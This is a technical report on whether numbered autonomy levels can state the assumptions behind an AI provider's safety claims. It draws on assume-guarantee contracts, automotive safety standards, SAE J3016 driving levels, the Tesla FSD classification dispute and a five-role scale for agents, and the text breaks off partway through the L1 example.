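# Autonomy levels for AI agents as a way to state safety assumptions

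## What it means for a safety claim to hold up to a level

An AI agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or paying a bill. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as taking instructions from a person, planning over several steps and acting through a tool, with each action changing what it observes next. How much a person takes part in that loop varies widely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines general-purpose agents as systems that "autonomously act and plan", but does not specify how autonomously. Researchers and companies have therefore proposed scales that grade an agent's independence in numbered steps, called autonomy levels.

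Most agents involve two organisations. The provider supplies the model and makes safety claims about it. The integrator builds the model into an agent and chooses its tools, its permissions and the people who oversee it. One company can do both jobs, but often the provider has never seen the agent built on its model. The provider therefore needs a short way to tell integrators which agents its claims cover. An autonomy level seems a natural way to do this, with a statement such as "our safety claims hold up to level N". To judge whether any existing scale can support that statement, we first need to know what would make it true.

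### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer receives about sixty supplier invoices a day. A software firm, the integrator, has built it an accounts-payable agent on a provider's model. The agent has four tools. It can read the shared mailbox where invoices arrive as PDF files. It can look up purchase orders and supplier records, including each supplier's bank account on file. It can draft a payment in the banking system, filling in the payee, account number, amount and date. And it can send a drafted payment, after which the money is lost unless the banks can recover it.

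The human approver is a clerk in the finance department. For every draft, her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount, the account number and the invoice itself, and she clicks "approve" or "reject". The send tool works only on drafts she has approved. She does not see which messages the agent read or how it arrived at the draft.

The integrator chooses all of this, including the layout of the clerk's screen. It could keep the same model and let the agent send payments under €500 without involving her, show her one daily total instead of sixty drafts, or add a fifth tool that edits the bank accounts in the supplier records. Suppose a fraudster emails a convincing invoice with "our new bank details" at the bottom. The provider can measure how often its model accepts such an invoice, but whether the manufacturer loses money also depends on who compares the account numbers, which the provider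 doesn't control.

### Safety in a context of use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts the "upstream" work of AI developers, who assess what a model can do largely apart from any particular use, with the "downstream" work of traditional safety engineers, who assess a product where people will use it. In its example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit its contact force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

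The same paper notes that downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million operations or fewer, whereas the model evaluations it covers, up to early 2025, reported successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) in the tens of percent. It does not call this rate unacceptable, because that depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and concludes that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice may be to avoid general-purpose AI altogether. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the view that safety claims about software are meaningless without the context in which it operates. If that context is written down, one can accept Leveson's view without accepting the paper's conclusion.

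Developers usually state the assumptions behind a safety claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to the most capable AI models and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Integrators should look at the scope, where the developer specifies the system and its intended deployment, lists the changes that would call for a new safety case, and states any remaining assumptions, such as that a certain safeguard resists jailbreaks. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the scope of a general-purpose system tends to be too broad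 for anyone to assess every risk scenario individually, and they suggest that developers may have to narrow it. Developers could do this by setting a ceiling on the system's autonomy.

Engineers from the older tradition have doubts about how AI developers use the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the AI literature treats a system as safe to release because pre-release tests found nothing bad, while aerospace engineers argue from decisions they made throughout design and development. The objection is stronger when there is an integrator, because someone else then makes the design decision of which tools and approver to use after the provider has finished testing. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, also ask for more than a claim with a boundary.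 In their pattern, the developer argues that the system is safe inside its defined operating context, which is all that "up to level N" covers, and argues separately that it remains safe outside that context.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Engineers who assemble systems from other people's parts have a formal version of this division of labour, the assume-guarantee contract. The supplier guarantees a property G if the surroundings satisfy an assumption A. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions, in which everything is a set of behaviours.

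Start with the set $\mathcal{B}$ of all behaviours that the whole system could show. For the accounts-payable agent, that means every possible history of invoices, drafts, approvals and payments. A component is the subset of histories that can occur with that component in place. The model is one such subset, $M$, and the deployment around it (tools, permissions, clerk) is another, $E$. When the integrator puts them together, only histories that belong to both can happen, so the working agent is $M \cap E$. A property is a set of histories too, namely those that meet some criterion. A contract is a pair of properties $(A, G)$. The deployment meets the assumption if $E \subseteq A$, and the model fulfils the contract if

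$$M \cap E \subseteq G \quad \text{for every } E \subseteq A.$$

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the model writes one draft per invoice and puts a wrong account number on at most one draft in 10,000. Let A be the condition that no payment goes out without the clerk's approval and that she rejects at least nine in ten of the wrong drafts. Then at most one invoice in 100,000 ends in a payment to a wrong account, and the provider can offer that as G. At sixty invoices a day and 250 working days a year, that is at most about one misdirected payment in seven years, compared with up to three every two years without the clerk.

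Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the provider cannot rule out bad histories with certainty. Bensalem and colleagues therefore keep the same division of duties but add a probability to the contract, so that the guarantee holds with probability at least $p$ among executions that satisfy the assumption.

If the integrator removes the clerk, $E$ is no longer inside $A$ and the provider has promised nothing. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) makes this explicit by putting each contract in "saturated" form, which replaces $G$ with $G \cup (\mathcal{B} \setminus A)$. Any history that violates the assumption then satisfies the contract. The integrator therefore has to show that $A$ is true, and the manufacturer should check whether anyone has. According to *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems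 Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), once the suppliers have shown that each component meets its own contract, the remaining work is to show that each assumption follows from something that another component guarantees or assumes. The maker of the banking system may well guarantee that no unapproved payment leaves, which establishes half of $A$, but no vendor guarantees that the clerk is attentive.

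Providers replace their models often, and the theory has a rule for replacement parts, called refinement. For saturated contracts, $(A', G')$ refines $(A, G)$ if

$$A \subseteq A' \quad \text{and} \quad G' \subseteq G.$$

The new part may assume less and guarantee more than the old one, but it may not assume more or guarantee less. A weaker assumption is a larger set, because more deployments meet it. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) calls this rule dominance, and *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that the new part works in a larger class of environments. Suppose the provider ships a model that errs on one draft in 50,000 and needs the clerk to catch only half of the wrong ones. The guarantee is still one in 100,000 and the assumption is weaker, so every existing integrator can switch. A model with a guarantee of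 one in a million that holds only if a second clerk countersigns is not a refinement. The manufacturer has one clerk, so the better guarantee does not apply to its deployment.

### How the car industry does it

Carmakers and their suppliers have worked under such an arrangement for years. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls for a safety case for the finished system, yet the maker of a chip or a software module often does not know which vehicle its product will go into. The standard therefore lets the supplier develop the product as a "safety element out of context". *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes the procedure. The supplier makes assumptions about the safety requirements that the vehicle will place on the element and about the design around it, then develops and tests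 the element against those assumptions. When the buyer later integrates the element into an actual vehicle, it has to establish that the assumptions are valid there. An element out of context can never be what the standard calls an item, a system that performs a function at the level of the vehicle, and a model relates to an agent in much the same way as such an element relates to an item.

The supplier states its conditions in a safety manual. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, defines this manual as a description of the constraints and required activities for integrating such an element. According to Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context*, many component makers were highly critical of the idea at first, but most now routinely produce the lists of assumptions.

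McDermid and colleagues liken the analysis of an element out of context to the evaluation of an AI model, and Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its makers create without explicit consideration of the final system. Šljivo and colleagues add a distinction that would suit agents, between strong contracts, whose assumptions must hold in every intended system, and weak contracts, which cover only some systems and carry their own guarantees. They apply it to a component that positions the lifting arm in two different construction machines. A provider could likewise require every integrator to keep an action log, and offer one guarantee for agents with an approver and another for agents without one.

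The method has known weaknesses. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that the supplier must analyse every way in which a buyer might use the part, and that this can be harder than analysing one real design. Their example is a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel, the rear axle and each front wheel, or the rear wheels alone. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also warns that when a supplier only follows a standard, the argument that its list of assumptions is complete remains implicit, and can fail if the standard's premises no longer hold. One such premise is that safety functions are fairly simple and adapt little to the situation, which fits language models poorly. The paper recommends an explicit argument for completeness, so that supplier and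 manufacturer can each check what the other has considered.

### The sentence as a formula

A complete list of assumptions for an agent could be very long. An autonomy level would compress it into one number, as the SAE levels do for driving automation, from 0 to 5, or as a scale of user roles does for agents, from operator to observer. Take it that a higher number means less human involvement. "Our claims hold up to level N" then reads:

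$$\text{for every deployment } D: \quad \mathrm{level}(D) \le N \;\Rightarrow\; C(D).$$

Here $D$ is a complete deployment with its tools, permissions, data and people, $\mathrm{level}(D)$ is its number on the scale, and $C(D)$ means that the safety claim is true of it, for instance that at most one invoice in 100,000 ends in a payment to a wrong account. A claim that holds up to level $N$ is an assume-guarantee contract whose only assumption is $\mathrm{level}(D) \le N$. The refinement rule applies as before, so if a provider raises $N$ for a new model and keeps the claim unchanged, its integrators don't need to recheck anything, but if it lowers $N$, integrators whose deployments are above the new limit lose the guarantee.

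Four conditions have to be met before an integrator can rely on the formula.

The provider and the integrator must assign the same level to the same deployment, a condition this report calls *shared meaning*. If they read the scale differently, the integrator will place some deployments at or below N that the provider would place above it, and will ship them in good faith. Suppose the clerk approves each day's drafts in one batch. The integrator may count this as human approval of every payment, while the provider, having tested with drafts approved one at a time, thinks of it as a person who looks in once a day.

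The provider can test only a few deployments, say all of them at level N, but the formula covers every deployment at N or below. Supporting the formula therefore requires, among other steps, an inference from the tested deployments to all others at the same level. This inference is sound only if the level determines enough about the risk for the claim in question, a condition called *sufficiency*. The fifth tool, which edits supplier records, shows how this condition can fail. The clerk still approves every payment, so a scale based only on her role would give the agent the same level as before. But if a forged invoice leads the agent to update the account on file, the draft and the record will match, and she will have no reason to reject the payment. Bensalem and colleagues seem to have had a similar concern. They define an agent's "autonomy envelope" as a triple $(L, \Pi, H)$, where $L$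 is the level, $\Pi$ is the permitted actions and tools, and $H$ is the longest run before a checkpoint. Theirs is a position paper that sketches an architecture, so it is not evidence that a level alone must fail, but they evidently did not think a level was enough on its own.

The other step is from level N to the levels below it. *Order* is the condition that a claim tested at N also holds at those lower levels. More human involvement should give people more chances to catch a mistake, but it can also add work that the tests didn't cover. For example, if the clerk types in the account number herself from the agent's suggestion, she can mistype it, which wasn't possible in the deployment that the provider tested.

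Finally, the integrator must be able to establish that its deployment is at or below N, using evidence it can actually get. This is *checkability*, and it requires more than agreement about definitions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns agents whose compliance with a contract a machine can prove, gives the example of a record that shows a payment within budget but does not establish that the service charged no additional fees. The paper draws on older work on software for the general point that a proof relates a system to a model of it, but cannot show that the model matches the world. In the accounts-payable agent, the log can prove that someone clicked "approve" before each payment left. If the level depends on a person reviewing each payment, the integrator also needs to know whether she looked at the account number, which the log doesn't show. To find out, the integrator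 would have to slip drafts with wrong account numbers into her queue and count how many she rejects.

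## What the SAE driving levels grade and what they leave out

The best-known automation levels are the six that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines for driving. They run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where software can drive wherever a person reasonably could. Many scales for AI agents borrow from them. SAE defines the levels in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which it has revised several times since 2014. After that much revision, this scale ought to support a sentence such as "our safety claims hold up to level N" if any scale can.

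The April 2021 edition is still current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). ISO/SAE began work on a successor in August 2023, but by September 2026 no newer edition had appeared, and the British standards catalogue still listed the 2021 text as current, though under review.

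### The driving task and its parts

The levels describe how a person and a system divide the *dynamic driving task*, which SAE International defines in section 3.10 as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users with lights, horn or gestures. It excludes strategic decisions, such as where to go and when to leave. A car that drives itself to an address its passenger chose therefore performs the whole task.

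*Object and event detection and response* (3.19) means monitoring the surroundings and responding to them. If a child runs out between parked cars, someone or something has to notice movement, recognise a child and brake. "Watching the road" is a convenient short name for this, though it also includes the braking.

*Fallback* (3.12) is the response when the system fails in a way that affects its driving, or when the vehicle leaves the conditions the system was built for. A person who performs the fallback can keep driving, for example by steering around a crash scene that the system could not handle. A system that performs it has to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue (3.16). Despite the name, this does not have to be the state with the lowest possible risk. Depending on what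 has failed, the car may stop on the hard shoulder or in its current lane.

The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the conditions in which the manufacturer designed a system or feature to work (3.21). It can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and geography. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

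### Six levels and the questions that separate them

| SAE level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
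| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The SAE levels grade only sustained automation of driving. Automatic emergency braking intervenes for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged, so a car with no other automation is at level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also at level 0 because it does not react to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead while the driver still steers, so it is at level 1.

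A level 2 feature steers and controls speed at the same time. It detects some objects and events but can miss others, so the driver has to watch the road and correct it. She doesn't have to sit behind the wheel. In one example from SAE International, the driver gets out and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. She is still the driver because she watches for hazards, such as a dog walking into the car's path, and lets go of the button to stop the car.

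Level 3 is the first level at which the system takes over watching the road. Within its ODD it performs the whole driving task, and the person becomes a *fallback-ready user*, who may look away but has to take over when the system issues a request to intervene. After the request, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds. SAE distinguishes this readiness from monitoring by noting that a person can hear a telephone ring without monitoring it. The user is expected to notice a burst tyre, which she can feel, but not that the glass has fallen out of the left-hand mirror. The definition assumes that people can return to driving within seconds, which has to be tested by experiment.

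At level 4 the system also performs the fallback, and a person in the driver's seat is a passenger who may sleep. The system must be able to perform the fallback in every case within the ODD, so a feature that can pull over by itself where there is a free hard shoulder, but needs a person where there isn't, remains at level 3 (3.12). SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support and a clearer boundary between levels 3 and 4 among the chief revisions of the 2021 edition. Suppose a driverless car stops in front of a large object, and an employee in a control room sees through its cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This is remote assistance, and the car stays at level 4. If the employee sometimes has to perform the fallback, the feature is at level 3.

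Level 5 removes the design restrictions on where and when the system can drive. The system must handle any road and weather in its region of the world that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, so it may still pull over and wait in a white-out or a flood. SAE accepts a level 5 feature that works only in the United States if the reasons for the restriction are legal or commercial rather than technical (8.8).

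Each step from level 1 to level 5 adds one item to the system's share of the driving: steering or speed, both together, watching the road, the fallback, and finally freedom from a limited ODD. The scale describes this division of labour about as clearly as such a scale could. Two engineers who know the same facts about a feature, including what its manufacturer expects of the user, should arrive at the same number. J3016 does better on shared meaning than on the other three conditions that an "up to level N" claim has to meet.

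### A level needs its operating conditions

In section 6, SAE International calls the division of labour and the conditions of driving orthogonal, and explains that the taxonomy collapses them into a single set of levels "for simplicity". The section therefore requires an accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 to include both its level and its ODD. People who quote the levels often omit this requirement. SAE calls the pair a *usage specification* (3.30). For example, "level 3 in high-volume traffic on designated motorways with full access control" is a usage specification, but "level 3" alone is not.

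SAE's own comparison shows how much operating conditions matter. The driverless people movers that have carried airport passengers for decades count as level 4, but they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers, protected from traffic and weather. A level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is technically much more demanding.

Suppose the maker of an airport shuttle shows that its level 4 vehicle has at most one collision per million kilometres, and announces that the claim holds "up to level 4". Read literally, the claim also covers the level 3 feature on the open road, although the shuttle tests provide no evidence about it, and every other level 4 vehicle, including a taxi in a city centre. Extending the claim to level 3 requires the condition of order, and extending it to other level 4 vehicles requires sufficiency. A claim about collisions meets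 neither condition.

A usage specification repairs much of this. In the notation of the previous section, let $O$ be the ODD in which the manufacturer tested the feature, and $\mathrm{cond}(D)$ the set of conditions that deployment $D$ will meet. The claim then becomes

$$\text{for every deployment } D: \quad \mathrm{level}(D) = N \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{cond}(D) \subseteq O \;\Rightarrow\; C(D).$$

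The "at most" now applies to the conditions instead of the level, which makes more sense because a feature that works on all motorways should also work on the motorways of one country. A claim about every trip, such as that the vehicle never exceeds 40 km/h, also holds for any part of $O$, but a claim about an average may not. If a feature covers 80% of its test distance by day with 0.5 collisions per million kilometres, and 20% by night with 3, its overall rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. A haulage firm that uses it only for night deliveries stays within the ODD but gets three times the advertised collision rate.

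To use the formula, both parties must also be able to write $O$ down. SAE explains in section 6 that its taxonomy provides less detail about the attributes of ODDs than about the roles of system and user, because the range of possible ODDs is very wide. A supplier and a buyer who agree on "level 3" may therefore still need to negotiate what "bad weather" means.

### The manufacturer assigns the level

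The heading of section 8.2 of SAE International's J3016 begins "Levels are Assigned, Rather than Measured". SAE explains there that nobody can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify the level of an automated driving feature. The level reflects what the manufacturer intended the feature to do and what it expects of the user. J3016 includes a flow chart for determining the level from a few yes-or-no questions, but SAE notes beside it that the information needed to answer them "cannot be empirically derived".

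Tests alone can't establish a feature's level. If inspectors make a car fail a thousand times and it pulls over safely every time, the feature may be at level 4. It may also be a good level 3 feature whose manufacturer knows of an untested situation in which the driver has to take over. A failed test doesn't settle the level either, since a feature designed for level 5 keeps that level even when it meets a road on which it cannot drive. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, an industry research consortium, had the same difficulty when it developed a method for sorting features into levels. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that correct classification would require the manufacturer to describe each feature's proper use.

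The user's behaviour doesn't change the level, and neither does the car's. SAE gives the example of someone in the driver's seat who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving. She has broken the rules and can no longer respond to a request to intervene, but she is still the fallback-ready user and the feature is still at level 3. If the feature issues a request and she doesn't wake, the car may have another function that stops it in its lane. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as outside the taxonomy (8.6).

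This rule makes sense for telling people what their job is, because the job stays theirs even if they neglect it. It is a problem for a safety claim, because the number of crashes depends on what the person in the seat actually does. If a scale for AI agents used the same rule, the clerk who approves supplier payments would still count as the approver even if she never looked at the drafts, and the agent would keep its level even though the provider's guarantee no longer applied.

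With cars, the company that assigns the level also designed the feature and wrote the owner's manual. If a scale for agents followed section 8.2, however, the integrator would declare the level, and the provider's promise would depend on a declaration that the provider could not verify by testing the agent. That is much less checkable than an "up to level N" claim requires, though design documents may help where tests cannot.

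A manufacturer also takes on no obligation by declaring a level. J3016 imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about how well a system performs (section 8.1). If a supposed level 4 feature occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback, one may say it is really level 3, but SAE considers it inappropriate to call the feature "non-compliant" or "unsafe" for that reason.

SAE levels apply to features rather than to whole cars. Each feature has only one level, but one vehicle can have several features (8.4). SAE describes a car with adaptive cruise control at level 1, a motorway assistant at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and automated valet parking at level 4. Its owner may use all four on the way to work. A safety claim that holds "up to level 3" would cover the first three features but not the valet parking, so one would need to know which feature was engaged to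 tell whether the claim applied at a given moment.

### Numbers without a ranking

In section 8.3, SAE International states that its levels are nominal and do not imply a hierarchy of merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment. The numbers only name the levels, as bus route numbers name routes, whereas numbers on an ordinal scale rank things. Level 4 is therefore not "better" than level 2. Fractional levels such as 2.5 or 4.7 are also incorrect because they would blur the strict division of roles that gives the levels their meaning.

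This seems at odds with the table, in which the system's share grows with every step. The history of J3016 suggests that the committee wanted it to. SAE took most of its levels from the German Federal Highway Research Institute, and the changes it lists include distinctions that provide for "a step-wise progression through the levels" (8.14). The two statements are compatible because the order concerns only the system's share of the work, which increases from 0 to 5. SAE doesn't claim that the levels are also ordered by quality, and nothing in the definitions implies that they are ordered by risk. At level 2 a person is supposed to watch the road continuously. At level 3 the system relies on someone who may have been reading a moment ago, while at level 4 it relies on nobody. These descriptions don't show which arrangement has the fewest crashes, and it is quite possible that level 3 has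 the most.

The SAE levels are ordered by how the human and the system divide the task of driving, not by risk. A safety claim that holds "up to level N" assumes that risk rises with the level, and anyone who makes such a claim has to supply evidence for that assumption each time.

Autonomy levels for AI agents borrow their numbering from SAE J3016, which avoids the word "autonomy". Section 7.1.1 gives several reasons. Researchers in robotics and AI long used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Later it came to mean much the same as "automated", and some people apply it only to level 5 while others apply it to every level. The word also obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside help. SAE calls a car cooperative rather than autonomous if it needs data from other vehicles or a control centre for an important function.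 In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system obeys its users' commands.

### The critics, and the defence that the levels are for communication

Most critics of the levels have read section 8.3 but don't think it helps, because people expect a higher number to mean something better. The Next Web (2021) compares the levels to those of a video game, which players complete one after another until they win, and concludes that "level" was a bad choice of word from the start. It also complains that carmakers advertise "level 2+", which has no agreed meaning, and that nobody enforces the definitions.

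Other critics object mainly that the levels give too little weight to a system's surroundings. Waymo's minivans on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles on dedicated tracks at Heathrow Airport have both been called "level 4", though they have little in common. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987, using simple technology, because its surroundings are tightly controlled. These critics think the scale is wrong to emphasize the system's independence and treat its surroundings as a qualification. They also think it encourages engineers to replace the driver rather than improve roads or find better ways for people and machines to share the work. They would describe the operating conditions first and drop the numbering. SAE can reply that section 6 already requires the operational design domain (ODD) to be specified. That is true of the text, but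 a reader who sees only "level 4" can't tell that the operating conditions have been left out.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) that much of the public confusion arises because the levels take an engineer's view of the system. He proposes modes that emphasise the user's responsibilities instead. Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) illustrates the difference with a driver who might be allowed to sleep on the motorway, where a level 4 feature is active, but would have to wake up and take control on local streets, where it isn't. The level applies to the feature, so the driver also needs to know when to take over.

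According to *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), a vehicle at these levels might be safe, but one that does only the minimum needed to conform to J3016 is unlikely to be. For example, SAE International notes in section 3.18.1 of J3016 that monitoring the user is mainly useful at levels 2 and 3, as a countermeasure against misuse and over-reliance. But J3016 imposes no requirements, so a feature without such monitoring can still be level 2.

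Defenders of the levels usually say that SAE meant them for communication. The first page of SAE's document lists among its purposes clarity and stability in discussions of driving automation, and "a useful short-hand that saves considerable time and effort". *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the taxonomy, found that manufacturers and policymakers do use it to communicate, internally and with others, and that the specialised vocabulary makes them more efficient. The study also found gaps in the audience's understanding of the taxonomy and in its coverage of the topics they need.

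The defence is a good answer to the complaint that J3016 is a poor safety standard, because SAE never offered it as one. It is less convincing when the levels end up in law, and the same first page lists "answering questions of scope" for laws, policies and regulations as another purpose. Companies assign the levels themselves, so once a level decides which rules a company has to follow, the company has an interest in which level it chooses.

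### Tesla and the declared level 2

In 2021 Tesla was letting some customers in California try a beta version of a feature it called "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told regulators that the feature was at SAE level 2, where the driver watches the road. California's rules for testing automated vehicles on public roads did not apply to level 2 features.

The legal scholar Smith (2021) objected that they did. Five years earlier, he had made the same complaint about Uber, which was testing cars it called self-driving without complying with the rules. He argued that California's provisions for "autonomous technology" must cover unfinished systems that still use a human driver for safety during tests. The legislature must have meant the phrase "autonomous vehicles testing with a driver" to refer to something, even if it may be an oxymoron.

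*Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), which Koopman co-wrote, relies on the last paragraph of section 8.2 of J3016, which bases a feature's level on the intended design of the production version, even while the feature is in a test vehicle. In SAE's example, a feature meant for level 4 is incorrectly classified as level 2 because a test driver has to supervise it and intervene if necessary. The commentary contends that Tesla's own description of what FSD should eventually do fits level 4. If Tesla answered that its customers would still handle the fallback in the finished product, the feature would drop only to level 3, which California also regulates.

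The second half of this argument depends on the premise that Tesla did not intend its customers to supervise the finished product all the time. If it did, Tesla's level 2 label would be correct, because the driver performs the fallback at level 2 as well, and levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road. Tesla's disclaimer was some evidence that it did intend this. It required drivers to pay full attention to the road, and The Next Web placed both "Full Self-Driving" and Tesla's older Autopilot at level 2 for that reason. Such instructions also matter under J3016, where roles depend on both the system's design and what the manufacturer tells the user.

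Watching Tesla's beta cars drive would not have settled their level, because a level 2 feature may also turn at junctions and stop at red lights, as *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* explains. Level 2 is distinguished by the manufacturer's statement that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, Widen and Koopman (2021) urged state transport departments to classify the beta release as level 3 or 4 "given the reality" of its capabilities. They also asked Tesla and the California regulator to work together on qualifying the beta testers as the law required. This may well be right as public policy, but it is hard to reconcile with section 8.2, which bases the level on design intent and rules out inferring it from a feature's performance.

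Regulators can reduce the problem by having someone other than the manufacturer check the level. When the US Department of Transportation adopted J3016 for its policy guidance in 2016, it let manufacturers determine the level of their own systems. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that the federal road safety agency would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed. Japan's transport ministry went further and certified Honda's level 3 car. Regulators could instead ask whether a company is selling a finished driver aid or using public roads to develop something more ambitious. They could then hold the developers to rules for test operations, such as those in SAE's separate guideline J3018, whatever level they declare.

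By 2025, part of the dispute was about the term "self-driving" rather than the level number. *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* (August 2025) describes Tesla's product as a driver assistance system whose user still has to pay attention to the road. It argues that regulators and developers, including Tesla, broadly agree that "self-driving" correctly refers only to a system whose user doesn't have to, and that this conclusion was foundational to several legal proceedings then under way around the world. In 2021, however, SAE had advised against the term in section 7.1.3 of J3016, because people use it for anything from a car with no driver present to one that automates any part of the driving task.

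The need for an attentive driver supported Tesla's case in the dispute over testing that the rules for automated vehicles did not apply, but it is also the main reason for calling the name misleading in the dispute over advertising.

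## The five user roles, from operator to observer, beside the driving levels

SAE grades a driving feature by the part of the work it leaves to the person in the car. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents in the same way, by the part they leave to the user. Its five levels, L1 to L5, are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper starts from work on robots and human-robot interaction and doesn't cite SAE's J3016. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels and cites the SAE levels as a precedent for basing regulation on such a scale.

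### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer has designed it to work without the user taking part. They adapt a definition from robotics, the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, by replacing ability with design and the human operator with a user who need not be human.

Autonomy is separate from capability because it depends on design. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before each action, and a weak agent can have a lot on simple, well-defined tasks. This is convenient for a safety claim because the integrator can determine the agent's level from its own design, without running a benchmark. If the provider ships a stronger model and the integrator changes nothing else, the level stays the same.

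Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's agency depends largely on its tools. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In these terms, the fifth tool in the accounts-payable example, which edits supplier records, would raise the agent's agency without changing its autonomy.

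The user is whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services. Suppose a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent replies with a question, the roles stay the same, because the chatbot made the initial request.

The role names in Feng and colleagues' scale refer to the user, while those in an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) refer to the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks for agents, lists both scales. Morris and colleagues have the AI as a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, whereas Feng and colleagues have the user as a collaborator at L2 and a consultant at L3. A contract that mentions only "the consultant level" could therefore mean Morris and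 colleagues' level 2 or Feng and colleagues' L3.

### One research request at five levels

| Level and user role | Controls the agent must offer | Example systems, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | User manages the planning; agent acts only when invoked or after approval | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2, collaborator | Control can pass from agent to user and back; both see the same record of progress | OpenAI Operator |
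| L3, consultant | Ways to draw out detailed feedback, beyond simple approvals | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4, approver | Requests for approval of consequential actions; conditions for approval that the user can set | Devin, Manus |
| L5, observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five levels to show that autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed. The agent runs on a model that can operate a graphical interface, and it can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer it shares with the user. At every level, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

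At L1 the user does the planning. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, and she can click a button for a summary when she reads a report. When she downloads datasets and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete her lines of code. It may volunteer suggestions, but it doesn't carry them out until she approves, and it avoids judgements such as which source is more reliable.

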